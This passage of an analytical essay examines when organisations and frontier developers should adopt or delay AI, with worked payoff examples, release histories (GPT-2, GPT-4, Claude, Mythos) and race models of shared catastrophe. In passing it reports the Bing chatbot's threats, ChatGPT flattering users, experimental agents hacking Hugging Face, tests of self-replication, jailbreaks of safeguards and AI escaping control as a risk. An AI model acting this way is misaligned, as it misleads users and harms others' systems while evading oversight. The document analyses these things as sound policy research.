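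Even the bank's own figure seems to support its decision only weakly. Two thousand calls a week, divided among 45 jobs, is about nine calls per person per working day. Unless the calls were long, losing them would not have left 45 people with nothing to do.

The harm from these reversals fell on different groups. Klarna's customers got worse service, the bank's staff lost their jobs or feared losing them, and Ford has to recruit people with skills it once had. In each case, withdrawing the software was easier than reversing the job cuts. The bank could have kept its chatbot running and postponed the cuts for six months to see whether the drop in calls lasted. Adopters can often split a deployment this way, starting with the part they can undo and waiting for evidence before committing to the rest.

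News reports favour dramatic reversals, so we can't judge from three cases how common they are. EMARKETER cites a survey in which 32 percent of American hiring managers had eliminated a job mainly because of AI and later hired for the same or a similar one. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work. But one of its analysts says the economy influenced most recent cuts, and a company that cut jobs because sales were weak may rehire because sales have recovered.

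Managers seem to expect too much from AI too soon. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

### Do firms hold back when their rivals invest?

If firms mainly wanted to learn from others' mistakes, a firm should be more willing to wait when it discovers that its rivals are further ahead with AI than it had thought. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports a relevant experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries.

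In late 2025, researchers asked each firm to guess what share of similar firms in its own country had invested in AI, and what share had in Germany, France and Italy. Most guesses were too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic firms. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figures and asked every firm how much of its investment over the next year would go to AI.

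Firms that had received the figures planned to spend 10.13 percent of their investment on AI, over a fifth more than the 8.33 percent planned by the rest. The effect came from news about domestic firms, while news about foreign firms had no significant effect. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors it expected to invest, a firm raised its own planned share by 0.57 points.

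Baumann and colleagues suggest two explanations. Firms may fear falling behind, or they may take their rivals' investment as a sign that AI is worth having. The effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that they fear falling behind, but the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, any wish to let others go first was too weak to offset these motives.

Rivals' investment in an AI system is useful evidence only if they had good reasons for it, and some may be investing because they have heard that everyone else is. A firm that reacts to the number of adopters without asking what they found could copy a mistake.

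An earlier experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, had a different result. Researchers, several of whom also worked on the European study, gave similar information to about 3,000 Italian firms. The information increased plans to adopt robots but had almost no effect on plans to adopt AI. About half of the firms already intended to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase, and firms may have found rivals' use of a new technology harder to interpret. The Italian study also asked whether firms planned to adopt AI, while the European one asked how much of their investment would go to it. News about rivals might lead firms that already use AI to spend more on it without persuading other firms to start. Both experiments measured intentions, and the firms may not follow through.

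### What can't an organisation learn by waiting?

An organisation that only watches doesn't get better at using AI. In the worked example, if the next model turns out to be 1.6, a firm that ran a pilot can deploy it at a profit and a firm that waited can't, since with the pilot 1.3 × 1.6 is just over the sunk cost of 2.

Some survey evidence fits this. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that a European Central Bank analysis of more than 5,000 firms concluded that adopting AI doesn't guarantee better results and that intensive use is what matters. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the most successful users had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents were in the successful group, and good management might explain both the redesign and the higher earnings from AI.

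Some of what staff learn about one model, such as how to work around its quirks, may not apply to the next. Tewari recommends pilots that answer questions relevant to any model, such as which cases need human judgement and how to measure the quality of the output. In the worked example, a pilot is better than waiting if at least a quarter of what the firm learns from it still applies after the model changes.

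Other organisations' experience may also not apply. The insurance company will not find out about problems in its own setting by watching others, however long it waits.

Staff may also be using AI in an organisation whose managers think it is waiting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers use AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms report using it in a business function. If staff are already pasting documents into a chatbot, the organisation bears part of the risk, and nobody is recording what works.

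Finally, a better model will always be on the way. An organisation that keeps waiting for the next one will never start, so it needs to decide in advance what would make it stop waiting. It also needs to decide in advance what would end a pilot, because pilots can otherwise continue for years without leading to a decision.

### Which tasks can wait?

The arguments so far suggest looking at these features of a task:

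| Feature | Favours deploying | Favours piloting | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that withdrawal can't undo | Little | Serious in full use, but a trial can contain it | Serious even in a trial |
| Share of later progress captured (u) | High | Low, or not yet known | Low |
| Most important thing still unknown | Nothing that would change the decision | How the system works with the organisation's own data and staff | Whether the model has a flaw that others will soon expose |
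| Benefit lost through delay | Large | Moderate | Small |

The first of two example uses at the insurance company is a tool that summarises internal meetings. Summarisation is already among the most common uses of AI, and De Lima and colleagues found that 71 percent of organisations investing in AI had adopted it. The people who attended a meeting can correct a bad summary, and the company can cancel its subscription. If the supplier replaces the model without charge, u is close to 1.

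In the worked example, cutting the sunk cost from 2 to 0.2 and setting u at 1 makes deploying worth 2.78, compared with 2.06 for a pilot and 1.62 for waiting. The company should therefore start using the tool. It should reconsider if staff begin to rely on the summaries for something more serious, such as deciding claims.

The other use is the agent that updates customer records, where a mistake may be permanent. As before, a working agent brings 100 and a failed one loses 150. The risks are also the same: a 20 percent chance that the model is flawed and an independent 12.5 percent chance of a problem in the company's own setting. Suppose a year of use by other insurers is certain to reveal any flaw in the model, and a year's pilot is certain to reveal any problem in the company's own setting but can't reveal a flaw in the model.

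| What the company does | Value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 25 |
| Run a pilot, with no news from other insurers | 39.4 |
| Wait for news from other insurers, with no pilot | 49.5 |
| Run a pilot while waiting for the news | 63 |

The pilot adds 13.5, or $13,500, to the value of waiting, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much on it. The agent could propose changes for clerks to approve, so that it can't damage records itself. The company could then go ahead only if the agent corrupts, for example, fewer than one record in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident of that, the company would need clerks to check about 30,000 proposals without finding a corrupted record, which would take about seven months at 50,000 updates a year. The budget allows 45 cents a check, which may be enough if the clerks would otherwise have made the changes by hand, but not if checking is entirely extra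 work.

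## What can a frontier developer learn by delaying release?

An insurance company can wait for other insurers to try an agent first. A frontier developer with the most capable model has nobody ahead of it to watch, so delaying release is useful only if the developer or others use the time. The developer can run its own tests, release the model to a limited group and learn from how they use it, or give other people time to prepare.

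Testing and limited release produce information, while preparation reduces the damage a release can do, even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Suppose a developer has the insurance company's figures, so that releasing now is worth 25, and a delay of about three months multiplies later payoffs by 0.97. The expected loss from a flaw is 0.3 × 150 = 45. If tests would find 40 percent of serious flaws, waiting is worth 0.97 × (25 + 0.4 × 45) = 41.7. If tests would find nothing, but outsiders could use the time to cut the damage from a flaw by 40 percent, waiting is also worth 41.7. With both benefits, waiting is worth 52.2. Preparation adds less when combined with testing because it doesn't help with flaws that testing has already caught.

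Test results are worth little if they can't change the release decision, but outsiders can prepare even when the release date is fixed. Most of the benefit of that preparation goes to the outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own profit will undervalue it.

Developers had different reasons for the four best-known delays:

| Model | Trained or announced | General release | Main purpose of the delay |
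|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | Study misuse and let others prepare |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | March 2023, in a later version | Do safety research and avoid speeding up rivals |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | Test and improve the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | June 2026, as the similar Fable 5 | Let others repair software, and build safeguards |

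### GPT-2: smaller versions first

GPT-2 wrote a continuation of any text a user gave it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the full model to a few research groups.

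OpenAI staged this release by size, letting anyone download the smaller models first and using them to predict what a stronger one would do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the second smallest, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model, so the delay produced information relevant to that decision. The company also reported that its detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

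The lack of visible misuse was weaker evidence, because few people had the full model and OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the versions they had downloaded. The delay lost much of its protective value in August 2019, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and improving it. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the company used their findings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found that they could not do so effectively.

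OpenAI learned less from these tests about how the model would behave in another company's product. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's official release, Microsoft launched a Bing search chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-4. In long conversations the chatbot produced threats and declarations of love, and within about ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft had adapted the model for its own product, so OpenAI's testers might not have found the problem however long they waited.

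OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up, but the company went ahead in March.

Anthropic had the same concern about accelerating progress in AI capabilities, so after training its first Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race between developers began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

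While Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, its researchers could study a capable model, but they learned little about how millions of people would use one. They learned that from ChatGPT, after OpenAI released it. Nobody can say how much sooner the AI race would have started if Anthropic had released first.

### Mythos: nine weeks to repair software

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which let partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software vulnerabilities, or mistakes that attackers can exploit. The main purpose was to prepare for similar models from rivals. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many rivals would have such models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

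Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

It did publish figures for open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

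| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, 18 days after the May count. Most of the open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported were therefore still unfixed.

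In May, Anthropic attributed the low number partly to maintainers usually having 90 days to respond before details become public. There must be other causes too, because by November the 90 days had long passed for everything reported in May, yet maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of those first 1,596 vulnerabilities even if all 629 patches were for them. Anthropic also said that it misses some patches and that maintainers are overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Between the two counts, maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, clearing the May backlog alone would take about 15 months, longer than Anthropic expected rivals to need to catch up.

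Outside critics doubt even these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and nobody has explained the difference from 629. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Most of the vulnerabilities may have been unimportant, or defenders may have learned of them before attackers did.

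The limited release did show that finding vulnerabilities had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic could have learned this from a much smaller trial, but that trial might not have shown how quickly volunteers would be overwhelmed.

### Safeguards ended the delay

Anthropic released Fable 5 because it considered its new safeguards good enough. Separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards, and on 9 June it announced that they were ready. The company had presumably been working on them for some time, but outsiders could hardly have predicted the release from its public statements.

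Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

On 12 June, three days after release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, and customers began regaining access on 1 July. Anthropic could reverse the release because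 the models ran on servers it could control.

It is also unclear how much defenders gained from this particular model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known vulnerabilities, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding new ones was less clear. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use, so discoveries may have surged because the partners could afford more searching. In curl, a widely used and unusually well-checked program, Mythos found one minor vulnerability. If older models could have found many of the vulnerabilities discovered through Glasswing, part of the project's benefit came from funding the search, which doesn't require withholding a model.

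### How long a head start do defenders need?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a release like this as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can release its new model to everyone, give it to the defender W weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both.

The defender has to find a vulnerability, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the vulnerability and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is public. Each player attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on the player's AI model. A step that succeeds with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average.

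Adding up the steps shows how the contest between attackers and defenders changes when both have the same model. The patch times include one week for shipping, and the exploit times assume that the attacker doesn't copy a patch.

| Model available to both sides | Weeks until exploit is ready | Weeks until patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
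| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly benefit when both sides' models improve together. When both sides have Mythos, the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch. When the defender has Mythos and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch is ready first, in 10.2 weeks compared with 11.7 for the exploit. In their simulations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's total losses almost unchanged.

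They attribute the attacker's lead to the defender having more steps to complete. But in their own figures, the defender ships first with the two oldest models. The attacker leads only with the newer models, which improved most at writing exploits.

The laboratory chooses the head start, W, to maximize the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, with two vulnerabilities to fix, the best head start is 24 weeks. It reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. It also saves the defender 3.48, compared with a delay penalty of 1.2 for the laboratory, where 1 is a week's damage from an exploit that no user has patched against. With only one vulnerability, the best head start is 12 weeks. Across four successive model steps, a head start was better than none in 80 to 95 percent of simulations.

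The success probabilities behind these results are GPT-5.1's estimates. The researchers gave the model a collection of benchmark results and had it play five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The simulations then varied the probabilities according to how much the five experts' estimates differed. But one model can make the same mistake in all five roles, so the 80 to 95 percent range probably understates the uncertainty.

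The length of the head start depends on other assumptions too. Landolt and colleagues had no data on how much a laboratory loses by delaying, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. They also considered at most three vulnerabilities, even though going from one to two doubled the best delay. They acknowledge that the game can't give a precise duration. It also leaves out rival laboratories that might release a similar model first.

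Glasswing's actual head start was nine weeks, shorter than either figure. But the game leaves out safeguards. After 9 June, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.8 answered such requests from the public. As long as the safeguards hold, defenders keep their advantage and the developer can sell the model for other uses.

### Quiet spells, patches and pivots

Developers also have to decide when to change systems already on the market. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) offers an explanation for a common pattern in which long periods without changes separate bursts of small updates and an occasional large change.

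In the model, a developer privately observes the condition of its system, z, which drifts at random. It can make a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as replacing the underlying model, which costs more and is harder to undo. Each change has a fixed cost K, so the developer shouldn't respond to every small movement in z. It waits until z reaches a trigger β and then resets it to a target z*. If V(z) is the value of continuing from condition z, the trigger satisfies

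V(β) = V(z*) − K.

The developer makes a change when its value, minus its cost, is at least the value of continuing without it. Patches and pivots each have their own trigger and target.

The developer also controls how often it publishes results. It stops publishing near a trigger, where it is almost indifferent between acting and waiting. New results then can't shift customers' beliefs, and the developer acts at a definite trigger instead of wavering. Customers can see that publication has stopped, so they don't treat the silence as good or bad news.

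An adopter watching for failures shouldn't count weeks in which the developer has stopped reporting as weeks without bad news, unless users or outside testers would have reported a failure themselves.

Buhai predicts that announcements will become rarer before a major release, jump at the release, and then give way to a run of patches. Researchers could check this against release notes, although staff who are busy preparing a launch might also publish less. The model is less useful for deciding how long to test, because its developer waits to avoid costly changes and already knows the system's condition, including any flaws.

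### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI has long argued that testing can't replace real-world use. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI and adapt to it. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

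In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that the kind of caution it showed over GPT-2 makes sense if AI that matches humans at most tasks will arrive in a sudden jump. If progress is continuous instead, it argued, developers can "learn from the current system" to make the next one safe.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that some problems become clear only after release. The company had worried mainly about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Similarly, a ChatGPT update's tendency to flatter users became clear only in general use.

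Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected the company's account of that release. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 iteratively, sharing lessons at each step, and that this had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump. He worried that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A developer can rarely have such evidence before release, when it is easiest to be cautious.

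Learning from the current system also takes time. The lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example, came only after its successor was out. If a developer releases each model before people understand the last one, it can't fully apply what it learns from one release to the next.

The argument also treats releasing in small steps and releasing early as one choice, but a developer can do the first without the second. Small steps help people adapt, and a developer that released every model six months late would give the public the same sequence of steps, with six more months to test each model. Early release needs its own justification, such as the benefits users would lose by waiting or the information that only they can provide. Competition may also make a six-month lag impractical for one developer to adopt alone.

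In the 2023 essay, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. It did not specify what evidence would persuade it that this had happened.

### Weights can't be recalled

All these arguments assume that a developer can correct its mistakes. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. When Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

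Suppose a flaw causes 5 units of damage a month and takes four months to surface. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it when the flaw surfaces, the total damage is 20. If the weights are public and people keep using them for two years, the total is 120. Finding the flaw before release is worth six times as much in the second case, so it justifies more testing.

Model weights released to a limited group may spread beyond it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A developer that wants to learn from a small group of users first can run the model on its own servers and publish the weights later.

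Even that would miss some risks, because people who have the weights can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested for this before it released its open-weight model in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then found that it was still less capable than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered as a service. This test is useful before an irreversible release, although it can't rule out that someone will later find a better way to retrain the model.

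Open weights also have benefits that are hard to reverse. Defenders can study and use the weights without asking a company for access, and no government order can suddenly take them away. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, lost access to the model for almost three weeks in June 2026.

### Risks inside the company

Delaying public release doesn't reduce the risks of using a model within the company. OpenAI used GPT-4 for programming, sales and content moderation before releasing it. Someone could steal an unreleased model, and an unreleased agent could damage other people's systems.

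The hacking of Hugging Face is an example, since the agents responsible were experimental. If a developer is worried about that kind of failure, it needs to run the relevant tests before its own staff start using the model widely, because a delay before customer release would come too late to prevent it.

A long delay can even make these risks harder for outsiders to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) warned that companies might use their most advanced systems internally with little outside oversight. A developer that postpones release can reduce this problem by giving independent testers access during the delay. Slowing development would reduce it more directly, but that is a separate decision from delaying release.

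### Have followers used the leaders' lessons?

Followers have copied some of the leaders' procedures. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Landolt and colleagues point out that these frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but not when each group should get it.

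OpenAI also restricted a model after Glasswing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so OpenAI was not simply acting on what it had learned from Anthropic.

Other followers have reproduced a leader's capabilities without its safeguards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview introduced a similar method of reasoning. Researchers at Cisco tried to get each model to comply with 50 harmful requests. They succeeded every time with R1 and 26 percent of the time with o1-preview. Even if R1 had had stronger safeguards, users could have removed them by retraining the model.

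Developers don't always use each other's published research in their release tests. In December 2022, before Anthropic released the first Claude, its researchers published tests for sycophancy and found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's views. More than two years later, OpenAI still had no such test in place when it approved a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

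## What if the first failure harms everyone?

A developer that waits can learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure. An AI system that escapes control, or helps someone start a pandemic, could harm the firm that waited as much as the firm that deployed, and everyone would then learn of the danger too late to act on it.

Suppose two frontier developers each have the insurance company's figures. A sound system brings 100, a flawed one costs 150, μ is 0.3 and δ is 0.9. Their systems share any flaw, a year of testing is certain to find it, and neither gains anything by being first. But now a flawed deployment by either developer costs both of them 150. Each can expect:

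| | Rival waits and tests | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 63 | 18 |
| Deploy now | 25 | 25 |

If the harm from a flaw fell only on the firm that deployed, waiting while the rival went first would be worth 63. Here it is worth 18, because the developer that waits still bears the expected loss of 45. It would do better to deploy too. If the rival also waits, the developer avoids that loss, and waiting is worth 63, compared with 25 for deploying.

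If the loss doubles to 300, deploying is worth −20, so a developer whose rival is waiting has even less reason to deploy. But a developer that is sure its rival will deploy can expect −27 if it waits, so it still deploys. Two recent models of shared catastrophe lead to opposite conclusions largely because they start from different columns of this table.

### Racing together or pacing together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and the yearly rate can increase as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently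 ends both firms' profits.

Developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both slow down to the speed of safety knowledge, g. Profits then grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

A profit of 1 a year that grows at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Pacing together is therefore worth

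1 / [r − g(α − β)].

A constant yearly hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing together is worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Racing is worth less when its denominator is larger, which means when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger of racing, and the right side is the extra growth. If the hazard rises with the gap, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

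Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and joint progress raises profits by 10 percent a year. Pacing is then better for both firms once the effective hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth ten years of today's profit, while racing is worth 12.5 years at a hazard of 3 percent and 7.7 years at 8 percent.

A hazard of 5 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and firms that care only about profit would accept any lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

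### Will they actually slow down?

Two firms may race even if both would earn more by pacing. To see when, let α be 16 percent and β be 6 percent, which keeps joint growth at 10 percent.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Can both racing be an equilibrium? | Can both pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 8% | Yes | Yes |
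| Above (1 − g)α | Above 8% | No | Yes |

The upper limit comes from the case where a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing down for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ and gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth. The leader loses β to the rival's progress either way, so β does not affect its choice. Above 8 percent, the leader slows down even though the rival won't.

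Between 5 and 8 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's system is just as advanced. But neither firm gains by speeding up if each expects the other to pace until one of them races, and then to race forever.

Even if an equilibrium with pacing exists, the firms may not slow down from their current position. If capabilities are already ahead of safety knowledge, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms earn no growth while they wait. At a hazard of 6 percent, two equally advanced firms in the example would pause only if safety knowledge could catch up within about 11 months. At 10 percent, they would wait up to 3.2 years. If they leave the slowdown too late, each may prefer to keep racing.

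Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's systems only at deployment, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. At a hazard of 6 percent, the firms in the example can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 3.9 years. If a lead matters more, with α at 60 percent and β at 50 percent so that joint growth is still 10 percent, pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds about five months. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training.

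Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Their calculation also assumes that a system creates risk only once a firm deploys it. The experimental agents that hacked Hugging Face show that this isn't always true, which is another reason to let outsiders see unreleased systems.

### The "suicide region"

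David Tan first circulated a much bleaker model in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The winner takes the whole prize V and pays a deployment cost I. If the system is flawed, winner and loser each suffer a loss D. With μ as the probability of a flaw, they can expect

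winner: (1 − μ)V − μD − I

loser: −μD.

A firm bears the expected loss from a disaster, μD, whether it wins or loses, so it ignores that loss and deploys as soon as V exceeds I/(1 − μ). But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + μD)/(1 − μ). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region" because firms in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

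If μ is 0.3, I is 7 and D is 150, firms deploy for any prize above 10, although deployment isn't worthwhile until the prize reaches 74. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 139 but leaves the first at 10, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without deterring any firm.

In Tan's model, a firm expects its rival to deploy whether or not the firm waits, so waiting never makes anyone safer (the right-hand column of the earlier table). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one firm holds back, its rival may too, and a more dangerous technology gives both a stronger reason to keep holding back. The two results differ because of this assumption about the rival's response. Tan acknowledges that cooperation can be stable if firms choose before a race begins, but assumes the rival will accelerate once the race is under way.

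Each assumption fits a different stage of AI development. Developers release one model after another and can react to each other within months, so a firm that slows down can see whether its rival does too and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits these repeated releases better. Tan's fits a final launch so decisive that nobody could respond to it. A developer that believes such a launch is near has less reason to trust in cooperation, even if its rival would have waited.

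Sharing the prize would also weaken the race in Tan's model. With D at 150, guaranteeing the loser about 46 percent of the prize would stop the two firms from acting before deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

People often hope for a warning shot, a disaster serious enough to frighten developers into caution but small enough to survive. Firms could then study what went wrong, which would restore some of the value of learning from others.

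Tan doubts that a warning shot would slow the race. If it only convinces firms that D, the loss from a catastrophe, is larger than they thought, they will still deploy for the same prize. It could even speed up the race. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.3 from its own system and 0.4 from its rival's. Getting there first reduces its expected loss by 15 if D is 150 and by 30 if D is 300, so a larger D gives it more reason to race. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

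This conclusion depends on what firms learn from the disaster. If they learn that flaws are more likely than they believed, they also see less chance of winning anything by deploying. In the example, raising μ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the smallest prize for which they would deploy from 10 to 17.5. This deters them somewhat, but they still deploy far too early.

A warning shot could have a much larger effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If it raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 4 to 9 percent, they could sustain pacing, which was impossible before, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A developer that wants warning shots to matter therefore has to convince its rivals beforehand that it would slow down if they slowed down too.

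### What does delay cost everyone else?

A slowdown that suits developers could still be wrong for society, because it would delay the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify.

Suppose AI raises living standards by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years' consumption. The yearly loss is then 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, and society should stop at once.

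As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually even a 1 percent annual risk of extinction is too high. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If it falls faster (utility with a curvature of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

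Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then trading one risk of death against another. The case for taking a serious risk of extinction therefore depends mostly on how much AI would improve medicine, and on whether it could deliver similar medical advances without the dangerous capabilities.

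Jones mostly compares using AI with not using it, but notes that delay could be better if safety research reduces the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long to wait before launching AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

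If safety research shrinks the risk at a yearly rate k, the best time to launch is after

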